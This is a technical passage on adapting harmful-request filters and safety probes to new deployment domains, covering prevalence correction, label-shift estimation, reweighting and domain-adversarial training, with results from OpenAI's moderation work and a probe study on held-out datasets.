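The correction multiplies every request's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking of requests, and therefore doesn't change the AUC. It only moves the threshold on the original score, which must rise from 0.5 to 0.999 to flag exactly the requests that are more likely harmful than benign in the coding assistant. In a probe like Google's, which intervenes when σ(f(X) + b) > τ, the correction subtracts ln 999, or about 6.9, from b.

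Most companies would rather raise several false alarms than miss one attack. Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, gives the classical rule for that case, which is to flag a request when

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − π_T) / π_T

If one missed attack is as bad as 100 false alarms, the classifier should flag a request when the likelihood ratio exceeds about 10 at a prevalence of 0.1%, or about 100 at a prevalence of 0.01%. For a classifier trained on a half-harmful dataset, these ratios correspond to scores of 0.91 and 0.99.

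The correction is accurate only if the filter is well calibrated, especially at the highest scores, where calibration is hardest to check. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the correction turns a score of 0.95 into 1.9%, 0.999 into 50% and 0.9999 into 91%. To tell whether one in 100 or one in 1,000 of the top-scoring requests is benign, a company needs thousands of labelled requests with scores that high. Calibration may also change in the new domain. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested a harmfulness score on paraphrased, translated and disguised prompts, and found that the ranking could be preserved even when the calibration and the best threshold changed. Prevalence explained only part of the change in threshold.

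Even when the exact prevalence is known, correcting for it can reduce the share of queries a system handles. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied a system that handles some queries automatically and abstains on the rest. When out-of-scope queries rose to 30% of the traffic, the system's precision under its old policy fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the true proportions restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then handled only 45.5% of queries automatically.

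### Estimating the new prevalence from unlabelled traffic

The prior correction needs π_T, which nobody has measured. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate it from unlabelled traffic with a method called Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE). The method uses only the filter's decisions, so it works even if the filter is biased or badly calibrated. It has five steps:

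1. Split the labelled source data in two and train the filter on one half.
2. Run the filter on the other half. Record the share of examples in each combination of decision and true label as a matrix C, the confusion matrix.
3. Run the filter on the unlabelled target requests and record the shares that it flags and passes as a vector μ.
4. Solve Cw = μ. For each class, w gives the ratio of its share in the target to its share in the source.
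5. Retrain the filter on the source data, multiplying each example's loss by the weight of its class.

Step 4 works because recall and the false positive rate (FPR) carry over under label shift. Besides label shift, the method requires that the source contain every class that occurs in the target, and that C be invertible. For a filter with two classes, C is invertible if the source contains both classes and recall differs from the FPR. Solving the equation then amounts to rearranging the formula for the flag rate:

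π_T = (flag rate − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

For example, a filter might have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% on a source pool that is half harmful. If it flags 1.089% of the coding assistant's requests, the estimated prevalence of harmful requests is (1.089 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 0.1%. The weights are then 0.002 for harmful source examples and 1.998 for benign ones, so each benign example counts 999 times as much as a harmful one in retraining. If the model is flexible enough, retraining with these weights targets the same probabilities that the prior correction produces without retraining.

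Lipton and colleagues introduce the problem with a pneumonia detector that normally flags 0.1% of patients but flags 5% one January. Its false positive rate (FPR) cannot have been much above 0.1%, so under label shift nearly all of the increase must be real. Most of a misuse filter's flags, however, are usually false alarms, so the prevalence estimate depends on a small difference between the flag rate and the FPR. The rows below assume a true prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 90%, and a deployer who believes the FPR is still 1%.

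| Real FPR in the coding assistant | Flag rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.889% | −0.12% |
| 1.0% | 1.089% | 0.10% |
| 1.2% | 1.289% | 0.32% |
| 17.4% | 17.47% | 18.5% |

The last row uses the FPR that Fomin measured on the Enron emails with a probe that had not trained on any of them. The smaller errors also distort the corrected probabilities. With an estimate of 0.32%, the prior correction turns a score of 0.99 into a probability of 24% instead of 9%. A negative estimate produces a negative weight, which would reward the filter for its mistakes, so Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero. In a two-class problem, that removes every harmful example from retraining, and the filter learns to pass everything.

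The error in the estimated prevalence is about 1.1 times the error in the FPR. To estimate a true prevalence of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, the deployer must know the FPR in the target domain to within about 0.045 percentage points, but cannot measure it without benign labels.

Sampling error is a problem even if label shift holds. An FPR of 1% measured on 10,000 benign chat requests has a 95% margin of about ±0.2 percentage points, which is enough to move the estimate anywhere between −0.12% and 0.32%. Narrowing the margin to ±0.045 points requires about 190,000 benign chat requests.

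Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the weights, but it gives little reassurance here because it limits the absolute error, and the correct weight for harmful examples is only 0.002. An error of 0.0045 more than triples that weight. The bound depends on the smallest singular value of C, which measures how close C is to being non-invertible. As a safeguard, their algorithm skips the correction when this value is too low, but in this example it is 0.44, compared with 0.5 for a perfect filter on the same pool, so the algorithm would still apply the correction.

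Reporting a range instead of a single number at least shows the uncertainty. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, compute a confidence interval for each entry of C and μ, then keep every set of non-negative weights consistent with all the intervals. If the FPR could be between 0.8% and 1.2% and everything else were known, the same reasoning would give a prevalence between zero and 0.32%. In a simulation with 100 source and 100 target examples, they found that using a single estimate made later predictions less reliable than their nominal 90%.

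The main alternative to BBSE is expectation-maximization (EM). It starts with a guess at π_T, applies the prior correction to the score of every target request, takes the average corrected score as the new guess and repeats until the guess settles. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), EM with recalibrated scores did significantly better than confusion-matrix methods in earlier comparisons. *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019) also found that plain confusion-matrix estimates had the longest confidence intervals of the methods it compared. EM benefits from using the whole score, but it depends just as heavily on the label shift assumption. If its only input is whether the filter flagged each request, it settles on the same estimate as BBSE, or on zero where BBSE's estimate is negative.

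A deployer can reduce this error by estimating prevalence at a stricter threshold. Suppose the deployer assumes a recall of 60% and an FPR of 0.01% at that threshold. If the FPR in the coding assistant is really 0.02%, the estimate is 0.12%, close to the true 0.1%. But the estimate now depends more on recall. If the FPR is as assumed but the filter catches only 30% of the coding assistant's harmful requests, the estimate falls to about 0.05%.

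### Rebalancing as a change of target

Developers often rebalance their training data by duplicating harmful examples, generating synthetic ones or discarding benign ones. Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, describe this as domain adaptation from the imbalanced data to a hypothetical domain in which half of all requests are harmful and the requests within each class are distributed as before.

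They illustrate the difference with two bell curves. Suppose a measurement x has a standard deviation of 1 within each class and averages 3 units higher for harmful requests than for benign ones. The table shows how the classifier with the fewest errors at each prevalence would perform on a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful.

| Prevalence for which the classifier is optimal | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Precision |
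|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 211 | 72 | 75% |
| 50% | 933 | about 66,700 | 1.4% |

Both classifiers rank requests identically and differ only in their thresholds. By the cost rule above, using the 50% classifier at a prevalence of 0.1% means treating a missed attack as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Xia and Klusowski argue that practitioners who rebalance want good performance on the balanced target because they care about misses. A company that must review every flag may not want this, in which case it should correct the threshold after training.

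The method of rebalancing matters too. Xia and Klusowski divide the error into what a classifier would incur with data from the balanced target and a "cost of transfer" for imitating the rare class. By their bounds, duplicating N harmful examples at random is about as good as having 2N examples from the balanced target. SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates new examples on the line between a harmful example and one of its near neighbours. Its bound has an extra term of order (1/N)^(1/d), where d is the number of input features. With 10,000 harmful examples and 1,000 features, this term is still 0.99, so adding examples barely reduces it. An upper bound can't prove that SMOTE is worse, but SMOTE did do worse in virtually all of their simulations, which used logistic regression.

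Training on the imbalanced data and applying the prior correction afterwards takes the least work. Xia and Klusowski recommend this where realistic examples are hard to invent, as with text. However, in simple models its error bound is about 1/√π times that of rebalancing, where π is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that is a factor of about 32.

### Weighting requests by how common they are in the target

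Under covariate shift, the deployer weights each source request by a density ratio, which compares how common the request is in the two domains:

w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x)

Because P(y∣x) is the same in both domains, a weighted average over the source equals a plain average over the target:

E_S[w(x) × loss(x, y)] = E_T[loss(x, y)]

In 2000, Shimodaira proposed training on the weighted loss, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) describes the strategy as widely adopted. Weighting changes the result most when the model is too simple to fit every kind of request well, because the weights then make it fit the requests that matter in the target domain more closely than the others. Some versions of the method use only labelled harmful examples from the source domain.

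The same identity gives an estimate of the target's FPR from source labels. In the earlier covariate shift example, security-related requests made up 1% of chat traffic and 20% of the coding assistant's traffic, and the FPR rose from 0.06% to 0.99%. Each security-related chat request gets a weight of 20, and every other chat request gets a weight of 0.81. The weighted chat labels then give the correct FPR of 0.99% without any benign labels from the coding assistant.

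Large weights make the estimate noisy. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that when a few examples have very large weights, the average behaves as if it used far fewer examples. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². If 100 of 10,000 labelled chat requests are security-related, and the filter flagged only about five of the benign requests among those 100, nearly the whole estimate depends on those five. Developers often shrink the weights to reduce the noise, either by capping them or, as *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses, by raising them to a power between 0 and 1.

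| Weights on 10,000 chat requests | Expected estimate of the FPR | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06% | 10,000 |
| Square root of the density ratio | 0.24% | 8,740 |
| Density ratio, capped at 10 | 0.55% | 4,920 |
| Full density ratio | 0.99% | 2,150 |

Shrinking the weights makes the estimate less variable but moves it back towards the chat figure. Here, even with the cap of 10, the deployer would expect little more than half of the false alarms that occur.

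In practice nobody knows the density ratio. A common way to estimate it is to pool n_S source requests with n_T target requests and train a second classifier to tell the two domains apart. This takes no labels for harm, since the deployer knows where each request came from. If d(x) is the estimated probability that request x came from the target, then

w(x) = (n_S / n_T) × d(x) / (1 − d(x))

With samples of equal size, a request with d(x) = 0.95 has a weight of 19, and one with d(x) = 0.999 has a weight of 999. As with the prior correction, a small error in a probability close to 1 greatly changes the result. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) therefore uses plain logistic regression for this step, because of its low variance, and caps the weights. Lipton and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that weights from logistic regression are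 correct, and that an unweighted filter with some bias may be better than a weighted one with high variance.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) notes that the density ratio is well defined only if the domains overlap. Exploit-code requests made up 2% of the coding assistant's traffic and none of the chat data, so computing their ratio would mean dividing by zero. The chat data also has no such requests to upweight, so the weighted training set can represent only the other 98% of the traffic. Capping the weights does not help, because it only changes the weights of examples already in the chat data.

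Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found an extreme version of this problem when estimating density ratios from the internal representations of four safety classifiers. The ratios were meant to adapt a method that returns a set of plausible labels for each request. For three of the four classifiers, logistic regression separated source examples from target examples perfectly. Every source example then appeared to have almost no chance of occurring in the target domain, so every weight fell to the minimum the software allowed. Because the weights were all equal, they had no effect, and nothing signalled that the adaptation had failed.

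When the data shifted over time, compressing the representations to 32 dimensions raised the share of returned sets that contained the right label by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma, two open safety classifiers. Leong did not repeat the measurement for other kinds of shift. His shifted data were also mostly harmful and his reference data benign, which probably made the domains easier to separate than two products' ordinary traffic, although classifiers can generally tell prompt datasets apart easily. Compression may also discard the information that distinguishes a harmful request from a hard negative.

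No density ratio can correct for a change in P(y∣x). If requests to scan a server's ports are equally common in both products but more often legitimate in the coding assistant, reweighting gives them a weight of 1 and leaves the filter unchanged. *Available Guardrails* tested such a change and found that only fresh labels restored precision, but this roughly halved the share of queries that the system handled. When 2.5% of outcomes changed, monitoring checks on 2,000 queries detected the change only 11.3% of the time.

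### The limit on what more source data can add

*Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (Chen and Feng, 2026) proves that there is a limit to how much a company can make up for a poor match between domains by collecting more chat data. The paper studies a classifier trained on a weighted mixture of labelled source and target data, so its deployer is better off than one with no target labels.

In such a mixture, a request's label depends on the sign of a weighted sum of one score per domain. Each score is p(x) × m(x), where p(x) is the request's density in that domain and m(x) = 2P(y = 1∣x) − 1 is positive if the request is more often harmful than benign there. In one of their examples, the target's score is 0.2 and the source's is −0.3. The mixture gives the same label as the target if the source has less than 40% of the total weight, and the opposite label above that. This threshold differs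 from request to request, so a single overall weight can give the right label for recipes but the wrong one for port scans.

Their limit comes from a simplified model in which a flat boundary separates the two classes in each domain and the source's boundary may be tilted relative to the target's. Let s be the strength of the source's signal in the target's direction, and τ the largest tilt that the deployer cannot rule out. With n labelled target examples and m source examples, the lowest excess error that any method can guarantee is, up to a constant factor,

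1 / [n + s² / (1/m + τ²)]

The term s² / (1/m + τ²) is the number of labelled target examples that the source data are worth. A larger source sample shrinks 1/m but does not change τ², so the source's value never exceeds s²/τ². If s = 1 and τ = 0.1, then 100 source examples are worth 50 target examples, 1,000 are worth 91, and no number is worth more than 100. This limit exists because several target boundaries are compatible with the same source, and even perfect knowledge of the source would not be enough to tell which one is right.

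The figures only illustrate the shape of the limit, because the model is simple and the constant factor is unknown. A misuse filter probably still faces the same kind of limit. From a hundred thousand labelled chat requests, a deployer can learn very precisely what counts as harmful in chat without learning how much the coding assistant differs. Without labelled target requests, the deployer cannot estimate s or τ either.

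In simulations with 50 target and 1,000 source examples, Chen and Feng rotated the source's boundary away from the target's. At 90 degrees, training on the pooled data did worse than training on the 50 target examples alone. A rule that chose the source's weight by testing on held-out target data avoided most of the harm, and at 135 degrees it gave the source no weight in all 100 runs. The rule needs labelled target examples, which a deployer without benign labels cannot supply.

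Reweighting also cannot correct source labels that are wrong for the target. Chen and Feng consider a source whose labels are usually the opposite of the target's. They train a standard type of classifier on the original labels with any non-negative weights. If there are at least twice as many source examples as target ones, its worst-case error exceeds the best achievable by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the source sample. Reversing the source labels gives an accurate classifier. Policy shift can create a similar conflict between source and target labels. A weight of zero would remove the outdated labels from training, but only relabelling can supply the correct ones.

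## Training features that do not reveal the domain

Reweighting cannot help with requests that have no counterpart in the chat data, such as the requests for exploit code. Another family of methods changes how the filter represents requests. A filter turns a request into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer turns the features into a score. Features are called domain-invariant if they have the same distribution for the coding assistant as for chat. With such features, a last layer that works on chat might also work on code.

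Learning them takes labelled chat requests and unlabelled traffic from the coding assistant, so a deployer can start soon after launch but not before.

### How domain-adversarial training works

Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and colleagues set out in 2016, is a common way to learn such features. It trains three networks together. The feature extractor turns a request into features, the harm classifier predicts from the features whether the request is harmful, and the domain critic predicts from the same features which product the request came from. Each round of training has five steps:

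1. Take a batch of labelled chat requests and a batch of unlabelled coding requests, and compute features for both.
2. Run the harm classifier on the chat requests and compute its loss, L_c. The coding requests play no part here because they have no labels.
3. Run the critic on both batches and compute L_d, which measures how well it separates the two domains.
4. Update the critic to raise L_d.
5. Update the harm classifier to lower L_c, and the feature extractor to lower L_c + λL_d.

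If θ_z, θ_c and θ_d are the parameters of the extractor, the harm classifier and the critic, the whole procedure looks for

min over θ_z, θ_c of [L_c + λ × max over θ_d of L_d]

The constant λ sets how much the critic influences training. When λ is zero, the training is ordinary training on chat. When λ is very large, the extractor does best by giving every request the same features, so the critic cannot tell the domains apart, but the harm classifier also becomes useless.

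In the original version, the critic outputs d(z), the probability that features z came from the source, and

L_d = E_S[log d(z)] + E_T[log(1 − d(z))]

The critic is the same kind of classifier that developers use to estimate density ratios for reweighting, and it has a similar weakness when the domains are easy to tell apart. Suppose a single feature equals 0 for every chat request and 10 for every coding request. The critic separates the two domains perfectly, and it still does if the extractor moves the coding requests to 9. L_d therefore barely changes, and the extractor gets almost no signal about which way to move them.

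The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. In the example it falls from 10 to 9. To approximate it, Markov and colleagues used a critic f_d that outputs any real number instead of a probability, and defined

L_d = |E_S[f_d(f_z(x))] − E_T[f_d(f_z(x))]|

where f_z is the feature extractor. The critic looks for the function whose average differs most between the domains. Its steepness needs a limit, since otherwise it could double L_d just by doubling its outputs. Markov and colleagues kept every weight in the critic between −0.01 and 0.01, and set λ to 0.01. They found training more stable with this version than with the original one.

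### The objection from unequal prevalence

A bound that Ben-David and other researchers proved in 2007 explains the method's appeal. If ε_S and ε_T are the shares of source and target requests that a filter gets wrong, then, apart from sampling error,

ε_T ≤ ε_S + ½ × (distance between the domains) + (lowest joint error)

The joint error is the lowest ε_S + ε_T that any single available classifier achieves. A developer can estimate the first two terms without target labels, and adversarial training lowers both. But the joint error also depends on the features, and nobody can measure it without target labels.

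*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which training lowers the first two terms but raises the third. In a version about requests, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are harmful. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are harmful. A filter that flags everything between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors in either domain. Suppose the extractor adds 1 to each source input and subtracts 1 from each target input. Both domains then fill the range from 0 to 1, and no critic can tell them apart. But the harmful half is the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target, so any classifier is right about each value in exactly one domain, and its two error rates add up to 1.

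Half of the inputs in each domain are harmful in that example. When prevalence differs between the domains, trouble is unavoidable. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the filter must flag the same share of requests in each. A filter's flag rate can differ from the prevalence only through its errors, so

ε_S ≥ |flag rate − π_S| and ε_T ≥ |flag rate − π_T|

Adding these together gives

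ε_S + ε_T ≥ |π_S − π_T|

If half of the chat training examples are harmful but only 0.1% of requests to the coding assistant are, the filter's error rates on the two must add up to at least 0.499. A filter that makes no errors on the training set would flag half of the coding requests, producing at least 499,000 false alarms per million requests. To flag only 0.1% of coding requests, it would have to miss at least 99.8% of the harmful training examples. Training pushes towards the first outcome because all the labels come from chat.

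Features that match only roughly weaken the bound. If every yes-or-no rule based on the features has flag rates that differ by at most δ between the domains, the minimum becomes |π_S − π_T| − δ. A perfect filter therefore needs features that reveal the domain. A single ideal feature would be 1 for harmful requests and 0 for benign ones. A critic that receives equal batches from the two products could be right 75% of the time by guessing "chat" for every 1 and "coding assistant" for every 0, so adversarial training would penalise the extractor for producing this feature.

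Zhao and colleagues prove a more general bound, which also covers features that match imperfectly:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ × [d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features)]²

The bound applies when the first distance is at least as large as the second. Here d_JS is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages how far each of two distributions is from the midpoint between them. The paper gives the divergence a maximum of 1, which implies base-2 logarithms. For prevalences of 50% and 0.1% and perfectly matched features, the bound is then 0.153, compared with 0.106 using natural logarithms. The simpler inequality, which relies on a step in Zhao and colleagues' proof, is more than three times as strong in this case.

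Both bounds apply to a filter that uses one threshold in both domains, but such a filter can still rank requests well. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in each domain, and the harmful requests are the top half in chat and the top 0.1% in the coding assistant. The features match and the ranking is perfect in both domains, so a separate threshold of 0.999 for the coding assistant would produce no errors. But training uses no labels from the coding assistant, so nothing in it ensures that harmful coding requests score highest.

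Zhao and colleagues also observed the predicted damage. They trained adversarially on one collection of handwritten or photographed digits and tested on another in which the digits occurred in different proportions. Accuracy on the target peaked in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined while accuracy on the source kept improving. The decline was steeper when they unbalanced the source by removing 70% of the examples of some digits. A deployer without target labels could measure only the source accuracy, so would not know when to stop training.

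### Matching features within each class

The natural reply is to match features across domains separately for harmful and benign requests, as in the generalized label shift of Tachet des Combes and colleagues. A filter built on such features keeps its recall and false positive rate (FPR) in the new domain, but its flag rate can change. For example, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% FPR would flag 45.5% of the half-harmful training set and 1.09% of the coding assistant's requests.

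Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that when the proportion of harmful requests differs between domains, features cannot match both overall and within each class unless they stop distinguishing the classes. They also prove that changing the features cannot by itself make the two domains alike, because it does not change those proportions. They analyse a remedy that combines features that match within each class with weights that correct the proportions. If both are exactly right, any classifier has the same error rate on the weighted source data as on the target data.

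Tachet des Combes and colleagues use the weights in adversarial training by multiplying each source example's term in the critic's loss by the weight of its class. With the weights from the earlier example, 0.002 for harmful chat requests and 1.998 for benign ones, the weighted chat data are 0.1% harmful, like the coding assistant's traffic, so the objection from unequal prevalence no longer applies. The algorithm estimates the weights much as Black Box Shift Estimation does and updates them after each pass through the data.

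Weighted adversarial training worked well on images. Tachet des Combes and colleagues generated 100 digit-recognition tasks with different class proportions, and it beat ordinary adversarial training on all of them, by 6.55% on average. In a harder test, they kept only 30% of the source examples from half of the classes. Accuracy was 75.7% with no adaptation, 83.2% with ordinary adversarial training, and 94.5% with adversarial training using the true weights. Estimated weights gave most of the improvement that the true weights gave. However, the reported accuracies are the best that each run reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires target labels.

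A misuse filter is a much harder case, because the class proportions differ more. Their divergence was at most 0.1 in the 100 tasks, but it is 0.31 (or 0.21 with natural logarithms) for prevalences of 50% and 0.1%. Errors in the estimated weights can also persist. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that if the classifier makes no errors on the source and the weighted source features match the target's, the estimated weights equal the weights already in use, whether or not those are correct. Suppose the filter initially flags 17.4% of benign coding requests, so that the estimated prevalence is 18.5%. Training may then match the coding traffic to chat data weighted to be 18.5% harmful, by giving many benign coding requests the features of harmful chat. The filter would continue to flag about 18.5% of coding requests, and the next prevalence estimate would be the same.

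Smaller errors in the estimated prevalence also matter. If the estimate is 0.32% and the true prevalence is 0.1%, a filter that is perfect on the weighted source, with perfectly matched features, flags 3,200 of every million coding requests. At most 1,000 of those are harmful, so the filter's precision is at most 31%.

Theoretical guarantees are weak when one class is this rare. Under generalized label shift, the joint error is at most twice the larger of the source's miss rate and FPR. If both are 1%, the limit is 2%, which is 20 times the share of requests that are harmful. Another theorem in the paper bounds how much the features can differ within a class once the weighted distributions roughly match. The bound divides by the share of the target's rarest class, here 0.001. Even for a filter with no errors in either domain, the bound is informative only if the Jensen–Shannon divergence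 between the weighted features and the target's is below about 0.000000125. The threshold is so low because giving all 1,000 harmful requests in a million completely different features would change the overall distribution by only 0.1%.

*Class-imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (Tan, Peng and Saenko, 2019) proposes COAL, a different way to match within classes. Each class has a prototype, a point in feature space that represents a typical member, and the classifier labels an example by its similarity to the prototypes. Training moves the prototypes towards nearby target examples and pulls the target examples towards the nearest prototype. COAL also trains on its own predicted labels for target examples, treating them as correct. For each class, it uses its most confident predictions, starting with the top 5% and rising to 30%. It samples source examples equally from every class.

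Tan and colleagues tested COAL against ten earlier methods on digit images whose class proportions were reversed between the domains. Eight of the ten did worse than no adaptation. Ordinary adversarial training reached 76.0% accuracy, slightly better than the 74.8% without adaptation, and COAL reached 84.3%. A newer method that matches overall features more closely did worse than older ones, which fits the theory. Without equal sampling from the source's classes, adversarial training's accuracy on one of the four digit tasks fell from 77.3% to 42.8%. On DomainNet, a large image collection with milder natural differences in class proportions, COAL beat adversarial training by only 1.4 percentage points.

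COAL's self-labelling would be risky for a misuse filter. With a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1% in the coding assistant, the filter assigns 10,890 of every million requests to the harmful class, but only 900 of these are harmful. The top 5% of them, about 540 requests, might all be harmful if the ranking is very good. The top 30% is about 3,270 requests, at least 72% of which must be benign, and COAL would train the filter to flag these benign requests too. They are likely to include hard negatives, because the features of hard negatives lie near the harmful prototype. The accuracy measure used in the tests would not reveal the problem, because it averages accuracy over the classes. A filter with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 10% would score 90% while raising about 100,000 false alarms per million requests.

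### OpenAI's experiment with unlabelled traffic

OpenAI tried adversarial training on real traffic in 2022, while building its moderation filter. The source was about 90,000 labelled public examples from academic datasets and web pages, and the target was text from the company's own products. Markov and colleagues gave the critic another 100,000 unlabelled production examples, then compared the resulting filter with one trained normally, averaging over three runs of each.

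They repeated the comparison twice with more labelled data, first adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples and then 60,000 labelled production examples. Each cell below gives average precision on labelled production data, first for ordinary training and then for adversarial training. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the prevalence.

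| Category | Public labels only | With synthetic examples | With production labels too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 → 0.730 | 0.726 → 0.745 | 0.943 → 0.939 |
| Hate | 0.417 → 0.491 | 0.551 → 0.476 | 0.843 → 0.818 |
| Violence | 0.490 → 0.529 | 0.532 → 0.531 | 0.640 → 0.633 |
| Harassment | 0.258 → 0.369 | 0.326 → 0.356 | 0.453 → 0.482 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 → 0.281 | 0.086 → 0.296 | 0.621 → 0.632 |
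| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 → 0.759 | 0.779 → 0.777 | 0.911 → 0.936 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 → 0.643 | 0.570 → 0.577 | 0.851 → 0.854 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 → 0.453 | 0.093 → 0.507 | 0.443 → 0.533 |
| Mean of the eight | 0.38 → 0.53 | 0.46 → 0.53 | 0.71 → 0.73 |

Adversarial training helped in every category when only public labels were used, the setting most like that of a newly launched coding assistant. The gains were largest where ordinary training had done badly. Average precision rose from 0.063 to 0.281 for self-harm and from 0.165 to 0.453 for graphic violence.

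Most of the gain disappeared once the filter was also trained on 60,000 labelled production examples. Adversarial training then slightly lowered average precision for sexual content, hate and violence, though it still helped with graphic violence. Markov and colleagues suspect that the model could not learn a representation that worked very well for both the public data and the production traffic. Compromising between the two is less useful when good production labels are available.

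The production labels improved the filter far more than adversarial training did. Ordinary training with the labels reached a mean average precision of 0.71, compared with 0.53 for adversarial training without them. The synthetic examples added almost nothing on average when the filter was trained adversarially. A company that can label its own traffic should probably do that first, and use adversarial training as a stopgap to help the early filter find requests to label.

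The figures for the rarest categories are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. The validation set had about 5,500 production examples. OpenAI found self-harm in 0.04% to 0.09% of its random samples, so if the validation set was also a random sample, it contained two to five such cases. A jump in average precision could then come from a few texts moving up the ranking. Average precision rose in all eight categories, which is better evidence than the size of the gain in any one category.

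### A test with whole datasets held out

Fomin had less success in 2026 in the study described earlier, where holding out a whole dataset lowered the AUC for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.996 to 0.912. To see whether the probes could be relying on each dataset's style, Fomin trained another classifier to predict which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations behind the 0.912 figure, and 96.6% of the time using sparse-autoencoder features, which re-express the activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

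Because the activations reveal the dataset so clearly, an obvious fix is to remove that information. Fomin tested seven standard fixes, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B. The changes below are in percentage points and cover all held-out datasets together.

| Fix | Change |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training against a dataset classifier | +0.4 |
| Removing 16 directions that predict the dataset | −1.75 |
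| Weighting examples by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign examples | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Setting 22 dataset-dependent features to zero (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None came close to closing the gap. Adversarial training also gave unstable results. It raised accuracy by 13 points on BIPIA, a collection of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, but lowered it by 9 on Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password. Fomin found no setting that both raised overall accuracy and stayed stable across repeated runs, but does not claim that none exists.

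The best clue to why comes from the second fix in the table, in which Fomin found the 16 directions in activation space that best predict the dataset and removed them before training the probe. Overall accuracy fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss came from the particular directions removed. The effect on individual datasets was much larger, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. The removed directions also contained 9.2% of the length of the probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random ones. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, which makes it hard to remove one without the other.

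Deleting individual suspect features did not work well either. For each feature j, Fomin compared its weight w_j in the full probe with its weight w_j^(−i) when dataset i was left out, and defined its retention as

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

A feature with a retention below 0.5 loses more than half of its weight, or changes sign, when some dataset is left out. Of the 50 most heavily weighted sparse-autoencoder features for Llama-3.1-8B, 14 were below this threshold. The count rose from 7 to 28 as the threshold was raised from 0.3 to 0.7. Removing all 14 features changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much of the same information.

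### Why the two experiments came out differently

OpenAI trained its critic on unlabelled examples from the traffic on which it tested the filter. Fomin's adversary was probably trained without examples from the test dataset, since the protocol excludes the held-out dataset from training. It could remove differences among the training datasets, but a new dataset may differ from them in other ways. For a coding assistant, this would be like making features from chat, email and encyclopaedia articles indistinguishable and hoping that features from code would match them too. A company faces this problem when it has no traffic from the new product yet, a case that Tachet des Combes and colleagues leave to future work.

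Adversarial training is also poorly suited to Fomin's datasets, because most of them contain only malicious or only benign prompts. A completely successful adversary would give features the same distribution in an entirely malicious dataset as in an entirely benign one. A probe would then flag the same share of each, and its two error rates would add up to at least 1, which is no better than guessing.

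Letting the adversary see unlabelled examples from the held-out dataset might not have helped. The Enron emails are all benign, while about 52% of the prompts in the other datasets are malicious. If a probe classified those prompts perfectly and its features had exactly the same distribution on Enron, it would flag about 52% of the emails, compared with the 17.4% that Fomin measured without adaptation. Correct class weights would avoid this in principle, but the developer would have to know that Enron contains no attacks.

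OpenAI may have avoided this damage because its alignment was weak. Harmful text was rare in its production traffic and presumably much more common in the public datasets, so matching the features completely should have caused many false alarms. But λ was only 0.01, and the limit on the critic's weights further reduced the pressure on the features. OpenAI also retrained the language model that produced the features, whereas Fomin used activations from a frozen model. Fomin does not report how strong the adversary was, so the two settings are hard to compare directly.

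The experiments also measured success differently. OpenAI used average precision, which depends only on how a filter ranks requests, whereas the objection from unequal prevalence applies to filters with a shared threshold. OpenAI could therefore have improved the ranking even if the share of traffic above any given threshold became far too high or too low. Fomin measured the original loss by AUC, which also depends only on ranking, but apparently scored the fixes by accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The best threshold for individual held-out datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so a fix could have improved the ranking without improving accuracy at 0.5.

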